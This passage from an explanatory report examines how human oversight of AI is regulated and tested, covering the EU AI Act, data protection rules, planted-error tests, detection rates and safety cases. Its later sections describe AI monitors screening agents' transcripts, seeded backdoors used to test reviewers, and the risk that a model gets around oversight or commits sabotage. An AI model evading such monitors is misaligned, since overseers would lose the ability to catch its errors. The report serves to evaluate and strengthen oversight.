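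Member states may be able to demand more from deployers than from developers. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets a minimum that national authorities can exceed, whereas the duties on developers are the same throughout the EU so that products can move freely. If this is right, a single country could not require developers to describe in their files how oversight can fail, but the Commission might be able to, because Article 11 lets it amend Annex IV in light of technical progress.

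### What Spain recommends

Articles 14 and 26 leave a lot to interpretation, and AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has tried to make them concrete. Its non-binding guideline, *Companies developing compliance with requirements* (2025), grew out of a trial in which companies and officials worked through the Act together. It uses two invented systems as examples, one that proposes how much public aid a family should receive and one that proposes doses for an insulin pump.

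Much of the advice concerns the interface. Officials who grant aid should see, in plain language, how accurate the predictions have been and whether similar families receive similar amounts. Technicians should see the same information in technical terms. Families should be able to find out why the system turned them down and what would have changed the result. The system should also record the action it proposed and the action a person took, so that an auditor could calculate how often people override it.

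AESIA recommends a "forced error" mode. The developer builds a function that deliberately produces some wrong outputs, such as an insulin dose that does not fit the patient's blood values. The deployer switches it on in a test environment, before launch or during training, and checks whether the doctor spots the mistake and corrects it. AESIA wants the function kept out of live use, where someone could act on a wrong output. This addresses automation bias much more directly than a warning in a manual, because it shows whether the overseers are paying attention.

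The advice on when people should step in is weaker. For high-risk uses, AESIA usually recommends that a person validate every action, even when the volume is high. It is wary of reviewing automated actions afterward, which it calls "human on the loop". In its insulin example, a doctor approves or adjusts each dose before the patient takes it. But the automated devices that Gaube and colleagues examined adjust insulin while the patient is asleep, and no doctor could approve each adjustment. Likewise, if the employer in the CV-screening example promised to review all 8,000 proposed rejections without hiring more recruiters, its staff would probably approve them in bulk, which AESIA hopes to avoid.

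AESIA's guide ends with a list of 32 documents that could help with the technical file. Twenty-four deal with how the system and its interface support the Act's other requirements, such as those on risk management, data and cybersecurity. The other eight cover governance, the forced-error mode, the level of autonomy and the means of stopping the system. The list includes a manual for the forced-error mode but not the results of using it, so a company could prepare all 32 documents without recording how many planted errors its overseers missed.

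### When the duties begin

As of December 2026, none of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for uses such as recruitment, but the EU postponed them in the Omnibus, formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. It entered into force on 27 July, as the law firm White & Case reports in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties will now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus cites late technical standards and guidance, and member states' slowness in setting up their authorities.

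A developer that lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the duties began can also keep selling the same type and model without meeting them, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Most AI developers update their products often, so many will lose this exemption quickly. But the rule gives developers some reason to delay a redesign, even one that would make the system easier to oversee.

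The standard on human oversight may matter more than the date. A company that follows a harmonised standard, a technical specification that the EU has formally recognised, is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. European standards bodies are drafting one for human oversight, called prEN 18229-3. The German standards institute, DIN, lists the draft in its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), which was open for comment until 7 October 2026. Under Annex IV, a developer that applies harmonised standards lists them, while one that applies none must describe in detail how it meets the requirements. Developers will have a strong incentive to test overseers if the final standard requires it. If it requires only certain features, a developer could gain the presumption of compliance while explaining less than it would have had to without a standard.

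Under the Commission's draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, human involvement does not take a system out of that class. The CV-screening developer therefore could not avoid these duties by pointing out that a recruiter makes the final decision.

### Human involvement in data protection law

Under data protection law, by contrast, involving a human can exempt a decision from the strictest rules. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing when these have legal or similarly significant effects. The article doesn't apply if a company can show that a person genuinely took part in the decision. This gives companies a reason to add a person who does very little.

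Regulators and courts have tried to close this loophole. Under guidance that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2018, human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. California's privacy rules on automated decisions, which businesses already using such technology must follow from January 2027, set a more explicit test. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision.

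These tests concern what the reviewer does, whereas Article 14 mostly concerns what the system enables a reviewer to do. If a recruiter can override every score but never opens a CV, the software may satisfy Article 14, but the recruiter would fail California's test. A developer that wants a meaningful oversight claim could include California's three conditions in its instructions. Meeting them still wouldn't establish that the reviewer catches errors, since someone can analyse an output carefully and get it wrong.

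### Why the product-safety approach is attractive

The best argument for the EU's approach is that it gives each organisation duties it can carry out. Workday can't supervise the recruiters at all its customers, but it can build an override, test its software and use the instructions to warn employers about its weaknesses. Employers can then choose and train their recruiters with those warnings in mind, even though they can't inspect the model themselves. If the oversight fails, an investigator can work out whether the developer never built the necessary feature or didn't tell customers about it, or whether the employer ignored the instructions.

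A documentation requirement also scales well, because the developer writes one file for a product and can then sell that product throughout the EU. If the law required a trial of the overseers at every customer, Workday's customers would need thousands of trials, and would have to repeat many of them whenever the software or the staff changed. Small developers in particular benefit from knowing before launch what they have to write.

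Inspectors can check most of the documentation without judging anyone's state of mind. They can press the stop button, look for the override, read the signed test reports and compare the instructions with the product. The developer also has to write the file before sale, which makes it harder to invent a justification after an accident. A voluntary record lacks this legal force, however good its questions are.

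### Checklists that certify oversight that does not work

The features that are easiest to inspect may not be the ones that make oversight effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) suggests that an auditor's checklist for Article 14 might ask whether the overseer has been made aware of automation bias, has had adequate training and has a stop button. An employer could tick the first item after showing recruiters a single slide, and all three could be true even if the recruiters approve everything.

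A longer checklist would not necessarily fix this. An auditor could add items such as the overseers' skills and the maximum length of a shift, at any level of detail, but Langer and colleagues doubt that such a list could ever be complete. Some of the Act's requirements are also psychological. An auditor can easily verify that a recruiter attended a course on the software's limits, but it is much harder to verify that the recruiter understood them. Without concrete standards, Langer and colleagues warn, "virtually any implementation could be considered compliant", and a company can always argue in hindsight that its own arrangement was the best possible.

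Langer and colleagues are predicting how companies and auditors will apply the Act. They present no data on audits, and there could hardly be any, since the duties have not begun. The Act is also stricter than the checklist they imagine. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively, so a developer whose stop button works but whose overseers have no realistic chance of noticing errors has not complied, even if an auditor has ticked every item. An authority reading the file may be unable to discover this, because the Act sets a much lower standard for the evidence than for the oversight itself.

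Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with experiments, for instance by testing the overseers when a checklist is inconclusive. They don't want experiments to replace checklists everywhere, because studies of overseers are expensive, require expertise and may not carry over from one workplace to another. AESIA's forced-error mode would make such tests fairly cheap, since the developer builds the test once and each deployer runs it on its own staff. The results could go into the technical file, but neither the Act nor AESIA's list of documents expressly requires this.

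## The case for testing the overseers before the claim is made

AESIA's forced-error mode is optional, so a developer can sell a system without using it. Some critics want the developer to test its overseers before it claims human oversight.

Ben Green makes the main argument in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022). He collected 41 policy documents: 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about risk-assessment tools that US courts and child welfare staff use. Twenty of the 41 restrict decisions made "solely" by machines. Fourteen stress that a human keeps discretion over the outcome. The other seven call for "meaningful" human input, but none defines it precisely.

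Green finds two flaws in these policies. The first is that they have little basis in evidence. They depend on people overseeing algorithms reliably, but most of the research he reviewed suggests that people can't. Rules against "solely" automated decisions share the loophole in Article 22 of the GDPR. Discretion helps only if people override the right cases, and Green found that they usually override the wrong ones. Even the more careful policies, which call for reviewers to understand the algorithm, rely on explanations that can make people trust a wrong answer more. He thinks the difficulty is partly inherent, because an agency buys an algorithm that predicts better than its staff and then asks the staff to check the predictions, which is harder than making their own.

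The second flaw follows from the first. If oversight doesn't work, requiring it makes bad algorithms easier to adopt, because people believe someone will catch the errors. Green's main example is *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), in which the state's supreme court let judges consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that judges have no reason to look at a score that may never change a sentence. If it may change one, much depends on how well judges use scores, and the court had little evidence about that.

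Oversight policies also give leaders someone to blame. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated properly, but he thinks the people who chose to build and use such a system are more responsible.

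His evidence dates from 2022 or earlier and much of it concerns risk scores, so it can't settle how well people oversee every kind of AI. He also cites an exception, in which an evaluation found that child welfare staff in Allegheny County overrode many of an algorithm's errors. But if oversight works in some workplaces and fails in others, that is a reason to test it in each case, whichever result one expects.

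### Who has to prove what

Green proposes that a government agency justify an algorithm in writing before using it for high-stakes decisions. The agency would first have to show that the decision should involve an algorithm. He would ban some uses outright, such as police facial recognition. For the rest, whether to use an algorithm depends on how trustworthy it is and how much the decision needs individual judgement. An untrustworthy algorithm should have no part in a decision that needs a lot of judgement. If the algorithm is trustworthy and the decision is routine, too much human involvement could make the results worse.

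If the agency wants people and the algorithm to work together, it must also show that the people can do their part. Green suggests starting with laboratory experiments on members of the public, which are quick and cheap and show where the collaboration fails, then running experiments on the professionals who would use the system. The agency would add a plan for monitoring the overseers after launch, then publish the whole report. It could not use the algorithm until the public or an elected body had approved it, much as the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, must approve surveillance technology.

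The most important change is to the burden of proof. Green wants regulators to presume that human oversight is ineffective unless the agency shows otherwise. None of the policies he surveyed required anyone to test people and algorithm together before use. Without this presumption, a developer can claim oversight until somebody shows that it failed. For recruiting software, the person who has to show this is usually a rejected applicant who has never seen the logs. Under Green's rule, the organisation that could have collected the evidence would bear the consequences of not having it, which seems much fairer than leaving the problem to the applicant.

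Green writes about governments, and a company doesn't need a council's vote to sell recruiting software. But his first stage can be applied to companies fairly easily, since he already expects developers to help run the experiments. A developer can't test every customer's recruiters, but it can test similar recruiters under stated conditions and limit its claim to customers that meet those conditions.

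Langer and colleagues apply the same idea to Article 14 of the AI Act. In the tests they describe, overseers monitor a system for a set time while researchers record whether the overseers detect bad outputs, intervene when they should and choose the right decisions to override. Researchers could also compare two designs, such as two ways of explaining a score, and keep the one that helps overseers more.

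Even a detailed checklist can't measure how often overseers catch errors. For example, *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) asks developers of hiring tools whether more than one person oversees each case, but a yes doesn't show whether those people notice one wrongful rejection in ten or nine in ten.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal-detection task, psychologists' term for picking out a signal from noise. The overseer gathers cues until they have enough evidence to step in. When a recruiter reviews a rejection the software has proposed, four outcomes are possible.

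| | The recruiter overturns the rejection | The recruiter lets it stand |
|---|---|---|
| The software was wrong to reject | Hit | Miss |
| The software was right to reject | False alarm | Correct approval |

A test has to measure both the hit rate (the share of wrongful rejections that the recruiter overturns) and the false-alarm rate (the share of sound rejections that the recruiter overturns). A recruiter who overturned every rejection would have a hit rate of 100% without distinguishing wrongful rejections from sound ones.

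Psychologists combine the two rates into a measure of sensitivity, called d′:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose Anna catches 60% of wrongful rejections and overturns 10% of sound ones, while Ben catches 80% and overturns 25%. Both have a d′ of about 1.5, so they are about equally good at telling good applicants from bad ones. Ben looks better if the developer counts only hits, because he needs less evidence to overturn a rejection. Requiring less evidence may be the right policy, since a false alarm means the employer has to look at a CV again, while a miss can deprive someone of a job. But the developer could get the same result from Anna by telling her to give applicants the benefit of the doubt, whereas raising d′ would take better information, more time or more skill.

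Gaube and colleagues divide successful monitoring into three steps: the relevant information has to be available, the overseer has to notice it, and they have to interpret it correctly. These steps help explain why an overseer missed a problem. More training won't help recruiters if the software hides the second page of a CV. If they see a foreign degree but don't know what it is worth, a brighter warning label won't solve the problem.

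Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for the hit rate. If the software wrongly rejects 300 people out of 8,000, a recruiter who approves every rejection without reading it will be right 96% of the time but catch none of the errors. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) recommend separately measuring how often an automated checker accepts wrong outputs, because a good overall score can hide a very high rate of these mistakes.

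The override rate, the share of the software's decisions that people change, is also no substitute for testing the reviewers. The ICO's *Human review* advises organisations to log overrides, so many will have the figure, but a low rate can mean either that the outputs are good or that the reviewers are not paying attention. Suppose recruiters overturn 1% of the rejections they read. They may be catching every mistake if the software is wrong about 1% of those rejections, but if it is wrong about 9%, they are missing at least eight mistakes in nine.

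*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI that writes and tests software, recommends comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. It treats an operator who never overrides a machine that makes errors as someone who is not reviewing. This rule is sensible when an operator has reviewed many cases, but it can be unfair when they have reviewed few. A recruiter who has read 100 rejections from software that errs 1% of the time has a 37% chance of having seen no mistakes.

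A high override rate does not prove that oversight is good. Green notes that some official guidance treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the decision is in effect automated, which encourages reviewers to disagree more often. They may then add mistakes of their own. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) also warns against equating a high correction rate with good oversight, and recommends reading individual cases alongside the numbers.

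### Planting known errors

Misses are difficult to measure in ordinary work because a miss is an error that nobody noticed. A tester can measure them by seeding the overseers' work with known errors and counting how many the overseers find.

For the CV-screening software, the tester could start from the risks in the developer's record: career gaps, foreign qualifications and unusual layouts. A panel of experienced recruiters would choose or write applications that clearly meet the requirements, and the tester would attach the kind of low score that the software wrongly gives. The tester would then mix these applications into a normal batch. The recruiters being tested would know that tests happen, but not when or which applications are involved. The tester would count how many of the planted cases they caught and how many they missed. To find the false-alarm rate, the panel would also have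 to judge a sample of ordinary rejections, including some that the recruiters overturned.

The planted errors should be rare. If a third of the batch is obviously wrong, recruiters will realise they are being tested and read more carefully than usual. The errors should also vary in difficulty, or the test will measure only whether recruiters can spot absurd mistakes. Asking recruiters how carefully they worked is not enough. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of programmers supervising an AI agent, distinguishes between how thorough people think they were, what they did to check, and whether they found and fixed a planted defect. It counts only the last as effective oversight.

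Other industries already do this. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) points out that the US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray feeds. US clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the regulator knows and the laboratory does not, and they face sanctions if they do badly. The ICO suggests "mystery shopping" for human reviewers of AI systems, in which the organisation deliberately gives them misleading information.

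AESIA wants to keep planted errors out of live use, which is clearly right for insulin doses but seems too cautious for recruitment. Wrongly rejecting an invented applicant harms nobody, and the developer learns far more from a test during a normal working day than from one in a training room.

Even a realistic test probably overstates how well overseers detect errors in real work because, as Pistillo and colleagues caution, people behave differently when they suspect a test. Seeded errors also cover only the mistakes the tester thought of. To find others, an employer can have a second person re-examine a random sample of cases in which the reviewer agreed with the software. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends this kind of audit to detect rubber-stamping. It also recommends training reviewers on cases known to be wrong, so an employer could use the same cases for testing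 and training, though not with the same recruiters.

### From noticing errors to correcting them

A detection rate covers only the errors that reach a reviewer, and noticing an error does not undo it. The simple measure from the review plan therefore combines three rates:

share corrected = coverage × detection × remediation

Coverage refers to errors reaching a reviewer, detection to the reviewer noticing them, and remediation to someone correcting them in time.

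Suppose the CV-screening software wrongly rejects 300 people a month, and recruiters read 1,000 borderline applications and a random sample of 350. If 110 of the mistakes are among the borderline applications and 10 are in the sample, recruiters read 120 of the 300, which is 40% coverage. They notice 60% of these, or 72. The employer corrects 90% of those 72, but has already filled the job in the remaining cases. Human review therefore corrects 0.40 × 0.60 × 0.90 = 21.6% of the mistakes. About 65 people have their applications reconsidered, and the other 235 remain wrongly rejected.

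Having the recruiters read every application would help a lot if they read as carefully as before. But without extra staff, they would have about 50 seconds for each one instead of five minutes.

| Arrangement | Coverage | Detection | Remediation | Corrected | Left standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters read a selection | 40% | 60% | 90% | 65 | 235 |
| Recruiters read everything just as carefully | 100% | 60% | 90% | 162 | 138 |
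| Recruiters read everything in a hurry | 100% | 35% | 90% | 95 | 205 |

If detection fell to 35%, full coverage would correct only about 95 mistakes. The developer could truthfully tell customers that a recruiter reviews every rejection, and two thirds of the wrongful ones would still stand. If detection fell below 24%, reading everything would correct fewer mistakes than reading the selection.

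*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) varies two of these stages in a simulation of SNAP, the US food benefit programme, in which AI flags possible payment errors and staff correct them. When the AI flagged 80% of detectable errors and staff corrected 60% of the real errors it flagged, 17 jurisdictions reached the target with AI-only review. When staff corrected all of them, 21 did. Raising the AI's detection rate from 60% to 100% while staff corrected 80% of the real errors flagged also increased the number from 17 to 21. A developer that improves only the AI's warnings may therefore be neglecting an equally useful improvement in how people act on them. Neither change helped with types of error that the AI could not detect at all.

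Adding a second reviewer usually helps less than people expect. Wang and colleagues note that the benefit depends on how often the second reviewer misses errors that the first has already missed. If two recruiters each miss 40% of errors and their misses are unrelated, 16% of errors get past both. But two recruiters unfamiliar with foreign degrees will tend to miss errors on the same applicants. If the second misses 80% of what the first missed, 32% of errors get past both, and the detection rate rises from 60% to only 68%.

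The rates also affect the trigger in the CV-screening record, under which the employer holds all unsent rejections if recruiters overturn more than 10 of the random 350. If that sample contained 10 real mistakes and the recruiters' hit rate was 60%, they would find about six, and the employer would send out the rest of the rejections. If the recruiters also overturned 5% of sound rejections, they would overturn about 17 a month, which is over the threshold, even if the software had made no mistakes. Nobody can interpret the threshold without knowing both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate.

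### How many planted errors are enough

Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. If recruiters find 30 of 50 seeded errors, the best estimate of the detection rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 72%. In the example, recruiters might be correcting anywhere from 50 to 78 wrongful rejections a month. This range assumes that the 50 results are independent, so the true uncertainty is wider if one careless recruiter handled 20 of the cases.

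The uncertainty grows when the developer wants a separate figure for each type of error. If recruiters find 10 of 17 planted errors involving foreign qualifications, the confidence interval for their detection rate is roughly 36% to 78%. But customers often need separate figures, because an average of 60% could hide a rate of 90% for odd layouts and 20% for foreign degrees.

Very strong claims need much larger tests. To support a claim that overseers miss fewer than 1% of errors, a developer needs to test them on about 300 seeded errors and find that they miss none. If the true miss rate were 1%, the overseers would have about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of catching all 300, so a perfect result makes a rate that high unlikely. Catching all of 20 seeded errors is encouraging, but a developer can't honestly advertise near-perfect oversight on that basis.

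A developer should publish how many errors it planted to test its reviewers, how it chose them, how many the reviewers caught, and how many false alarms they raised, along with the percentage caught. "Our reviewers catch 95% of errors" could mean 19 out of 20 or 950 out of 1,000.

### Work that nobody can review case by case

Some AI systems produce so much work that people review almost none of it. Pistillo and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, examine the AI agents that do research and engineering inside AI companies. At Anthropic, AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, and people review about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that those 50 are at most about one in a million of all the transcripts on the company's most-used internal platform.

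For such work they propose seeding flaws, such as a backdoor in a piece of code, across all of the agents' activity. A flaw in work that nobody examines counts as a miss, so the test measures together how much of the work is examined and how reliably flaws are caught. This includes how well the AI monitors that select what people see perform. Apollo has already tested some companies' monitors in this way, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the human reviewers who come after the monitors.

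They also want companies to report the time from an agent's action to a flag, from the flag to a human review, and from the review to a fix. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company took 2.5 hours to stop the run. An agent can do a lot in that time. Delays could grow quickly in an emergency. A team that reviews 50 transcripts a week would need almost two years to clear 5,000 flags, although it would presumably speed up.

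*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests looking back at a random sample of AI-generated work. For each item, the company would record whether a person had reviewed it, what defects it contained, how severe they were, and whether anyone found them before the work went into use. This method uses real errors, but the results arrive late and omit defects that nobody ever finds.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose testing whether the people responsible for a piece of AI-assisted research understand it. An auditor picks an important contribution, such as a change to how the company trains a model, and studies it without telling the team. The team then gets short notice of a meeting, perhaps 90 minutes long, that resembles a thesis defence. Team members explain what the contribution does, why they designed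 it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display documents, but not to answer questions.

How well the team must understand something depends on the subject. Somebody on the team must thoroughly understand the design, how the software behaves and the process that produced it. The team must be familiar with the findings. Nobody has to explain why the underlying model behaves as it does, since often nobody in the field can. The auditors look for evidence that the team understood the work when it approved it, so studying just before the audit should not help.

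A contribution can pass, pass with conditions or fail. After a failure, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the team has filled the gap. After repeated failures, the unit can lose its authority to release anything, and the company may have to withdraw what it has already released. Individuals face no punishment, because people who fear for their jobs have more reason to hide what they don't know.

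Auditors can detect a widespread loss of understanding from a fairly small random sample. If a quarter of all contributions would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance. The method is much better at showing that a company has broadly lost track of its own work than at finding a single project that nobody understands.

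Bodkin and colleagues have some evidence that this loss of attention is under way. In the open-source AI projects they studied, people still reviewed about 80% of code changes with no detectable AI use, the same as in early 2024. But by June 2026, review comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46% of their earlier level for these changes, and to 36% for changes with detected AI use. Comments are a rough measure of attention, because a reviewer may have nothing to say about good code. Still, a company that reported only the share of changes reviewed would have missed the decline.

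No company has yet piloted comprehension audits, and the grading rules are untested. The audits also don't measure how well a team detects errors. A team might explain its design perfectly and still overlook a backdoor, so a developer would also need to test the team with seeded errors. But a team that can't explain what it approved lacks the knowledge that Sterz and colleagues require of an effective overseer, and an auditor can establish this without knowing what errors the work contains.

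### Objections to testing

Langer and colleagues worry about the effort testing takes, which depends heavily on the claim. For the CV-screening customer, reviewing 50 planted applications at five minutes each would take about four hours, on top of 113 hours of normal review. Reviewing 300 would take 25 hours. The larger test might be excessive for recruitment and far too small for a system that can kill people. A regulator could scale the requirement to the risk and let developers of low-risk products test a small sample of customers once a year. Developers could also share the planted cases with customers, so that each employer wouldn't have to write its own.

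Testing can also save money. Wang and colleagues cite READY, a method for finding the cheapest review policy that meets a reliability target. READY showed that two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points needed human review of 39.2% and 29.6% of cases to reach the same target. A company that relied on accuracy alone could pay for about a third more review than it needed.

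A harder problem is that recruiters in a quiet laboratory may do much better than recruiters at a busy employer in December. The developer can respond by stating the test conditions, such as five minutes per application and a hidden score, and by asking each customer to run a short version on its own staff. Twenty planted errors would be enough to reveal when a team that should catch 60% of them is catching almost none, though not enough to measure its detection rate precisely.

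Any result also goes out of date. Staff leave, and a new version of the model makes different mistakes, so the old planted errors may no longer resemble the real ones. Langer and colleagues note that nobody has settled how often to repeat the tests. The review plan that Manheim and Homewood propose could call for a new test after the model, the interface or the reviewers' workload changes, or once a set share of the staff has left. It should also set fixed intervals, since reviewers can grow complacent when nothing changes. A developer that updates its model every week can't realistically run a full test each time, but it could run a few planted errors continuously and save the full test for larger changes.

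The hardest objection is that some questions have no agreed right answer. A tester can plant a qualified applicant with an absurdly low score, but can't plant "an unfair hiring round" without first deciding what fairness means. Langer and colleagues point out that there are several definitions and that a system can't satisfy all of them at once.

Tests can still cover part of the problem. The tester could plant pairs of applications that are identical except for a name that suggests a different sex or ethnicity, give them different scores, and see whether anyone notices. The tester could also give the analyst who compares rejection rates a set of results with a planted gap between equally qualified groups. Both tests would show whether the overseers can apply the developer's definition of fairness, but not whether that definition is right. The developer would therefore have to state which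 definition it used, and an applicant who preferred another could fairly object that nobody had tested for it.

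## The case for a full argument that the oversight is sufficient

A developer can keep good records, follow the EU's rules and test its overseers, and still not know whether the oversight is good enough. In the CV-screening example, recruiters corrected about 65 of 300 wrongful rejections a month. Even if that figure is right, it doesn't show whether leaving the other 235 uncorrected is acceptable. Some people therefore want the developer to write an argument, based on the records and test results, that the risk remaining with this oversight is acceptable for this use.

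Manheim and Homewood treat their seven-field record as one input to an argument that the oversight is sufficient. The developer would also have to explain how it deals with each way the oversight can fail. Manheim and Homewood would accept a fairly short explanation in a model card, the summary developers publish with a model, but they also mention a more formal option, the safety case.

### The parts of a safety case

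A safety case has four main parts:

- The claim is the conclusion, such as "this system is safe enough for this use".
- The evidence is the data behind it, such as logs, audits and test results.
- The argument explains why the evidence is enough to support the claim.
- The assumptions are the conditions that must hold for the argument to work, including where and how people use the system.

The claim has to be about an outcome. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) contrasts this with claims about a product, such as that its design follows a standard, and claims about a process, such as that the company used the best available tests. A developer could support a product claim by showing that its software has a working override, and a process claim by showing that it tested 40 recruiters, even if the system wrongly rejects hundreds of people a month.

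Developers are most likely to leave out the argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a published framework in which the claim that an AI system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no explanation of why that evidence is enough.

The UK nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965, and offshore energy, aviation and healthcare later adopted it. Regulators in these industries tend to set a goal and leave each company to argue that its plant or aircraft meets it. As Feakins and colleagues explain, UK regulators generally expect companies to keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable". A company must keep reducing a risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A named risk owner then decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

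In the CV-screening example, reading every proposed rejection carefully would take another 554 hours a month and save about 97 more qualified applicants from rejection, at under six hours of work for each. The employer might still decide against it, but would have trouble arguing under this test that the extra work was grossly disproportionate.

The UK AI Security Institute, or AISI (a different body from Spain's AESIA), took up safety cases in 2024. It reasoned that existing models were too weak to cause the most severe harms, so developers could rely on tests showing what the models could not do, but that developers of much stronger models would need other arguments. AISI began to sketch possible arguments with two frontier AI companies and several research groups. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at AISI later presented safety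 cases as a way for developers to act on the plans in their safety frameworks, documents explaining how they will measure and reduce major risks.

### A safety case for a coding agent

Suppose a payroll company uses an AI agent to write changes to its software, and an engineer approves each change before it goes live. The agent's developer wants to claim that this oversight is sufficient because only about one serious defect a month gets through, which the company can tolerate. A short safety case might look like this.

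| Step in the argument | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No change goes live without an engineer's approval. | Permission settings, and a comparison of the approval log with the list of live changes | Nobody bypasses the rule in an emergency. |
| 2. Of 400 changes a month, about 8 contain a serious defect. | An audit of 500 past changes, chosen at random, found 10. | The next version of the agent makes no more mistakes than this one. |
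| 3. Automated tests stop 4 of the 8. | The tests had flagged 5 of the 10 defects in the audit. | Engineers keep the tests up to date. |
| 4. Engineers notice 3 of the remaining 4. This step is the most likely to fail. | Engineers found 30 of 40 planted defects. | They have as much time as they had in the test, and real defects are no harder to spot. |
| 5. One serious defect a month is acceptable. | The company has corrected past payment errors within two days. | Somebody notices the wrong payments. |

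The developer gets its figure by multiplying:

400 changes × 2% with a serious defect × 50% that pass the tests × 25% that engineers miss = 1 a month

Both numbers could be accurate and the result still wrong. Engineers only see defects that have passed the automated tests, and these are probably harder to spot than average. If the tester planted defects that the automated tests would have stopped anyway, the engineers' 75% is weak evidence of how well they catch the defects that actually reach them. Nobody would find this mistake by reading the audit and the test report separately, but it becomes visible when the developer has to explain why it can multiply the two numbers.

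Step 4 is the weakest because it depends on the engineer understanding the change, and an engineer can approve a change without understanding it. Manheim and Homewood put more trust in automated tests and formal proofs than in a person watching in real time. The problem is growing as AI writes more of the code. Bodkin and colleagues report that AI writes at least 75% of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic estimated that as of August 2026 Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work, meaning Claude completes most of a task while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Bodkin and colleagues note that a person can do all of this without understanding the result.

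The evidence for step 4 is also thin. After a test with 40 planted defects, the engineers' true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 60%, and after an audit of 500 changes, the agent's true error rate could be as high as 3.6%. At those rates, nearly three serious defects a month would go live instead of one. A heavier workload could also let more defects through. If the agent proposed 800 changes a month and the engineers, with half as much time for each, caught only half of the defects that reached them, four would go live each month.

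The developer could therefore claim less, or limit the number of changes each engineer receives. It could also run a larger test, since studies of people supervising coding agents elsewhere may not apply to this company's engineers. If it had stopped at "an engineer approves every change", it probably would not have seen the need for any of these steps.

### What frontier developers have to write

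Lawmakers now require the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models to provide parts of such an argument. The EU comes closest, through a voluntary code of practice that developers can use to show they comply with the AI Act. A company that follows the code writes a Safety and Security Framework, which covers how it assesses and reduces severe risks and how much risk it will accept. It also sends the Commission's AI Office a Model Report on each covered model. In that report, it must justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

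In the code, human oversight is mainly a factor that affects risk. Developers are expected to consider how much oversight a model operates under and whether people could lose the ability to direct, change or shut down the model. The code doesn't require developers to give a figure for how many of the model's errors people catch.

According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the framework must also allocate responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. The company must give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. "Oversight" here has yet another meaning, that senior people supervise how the company manages risk, so a company could allocate all four responsibilities well without anyone reading its agents' code.

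California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to release a transparency report with each new model. The framework must cover risks from the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight mechanisms. Developers also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of these risks. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes certain serious harms that a model causes while acting without meaningful human oversight, but lawmakers did not define "meaningful".

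New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, largely follows California's approach. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risk and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. An incident report can show that oversight failed, but only after the incident has happened.

All three sets of rules concern catastrophic risks, so the developer of the payroll agent wouldn't have to include its approval process in any of these documents unless the process affected such a risk.

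### Anthropic's risk reports

Some companies publish more than the law requires. Anthropic wrote a separate document to comply with SB 53 and publishes its Risk Reports under a voluntary policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The reports explain how a model's capabilities, the threats it could pose and the company's safeguards relate to one another, and estimate the overall risk. The policy also recommends that every frontier developer make a "strong argument" that its AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic aims to meet that standard, but has not committed to doing so regardless of what its competitors do.

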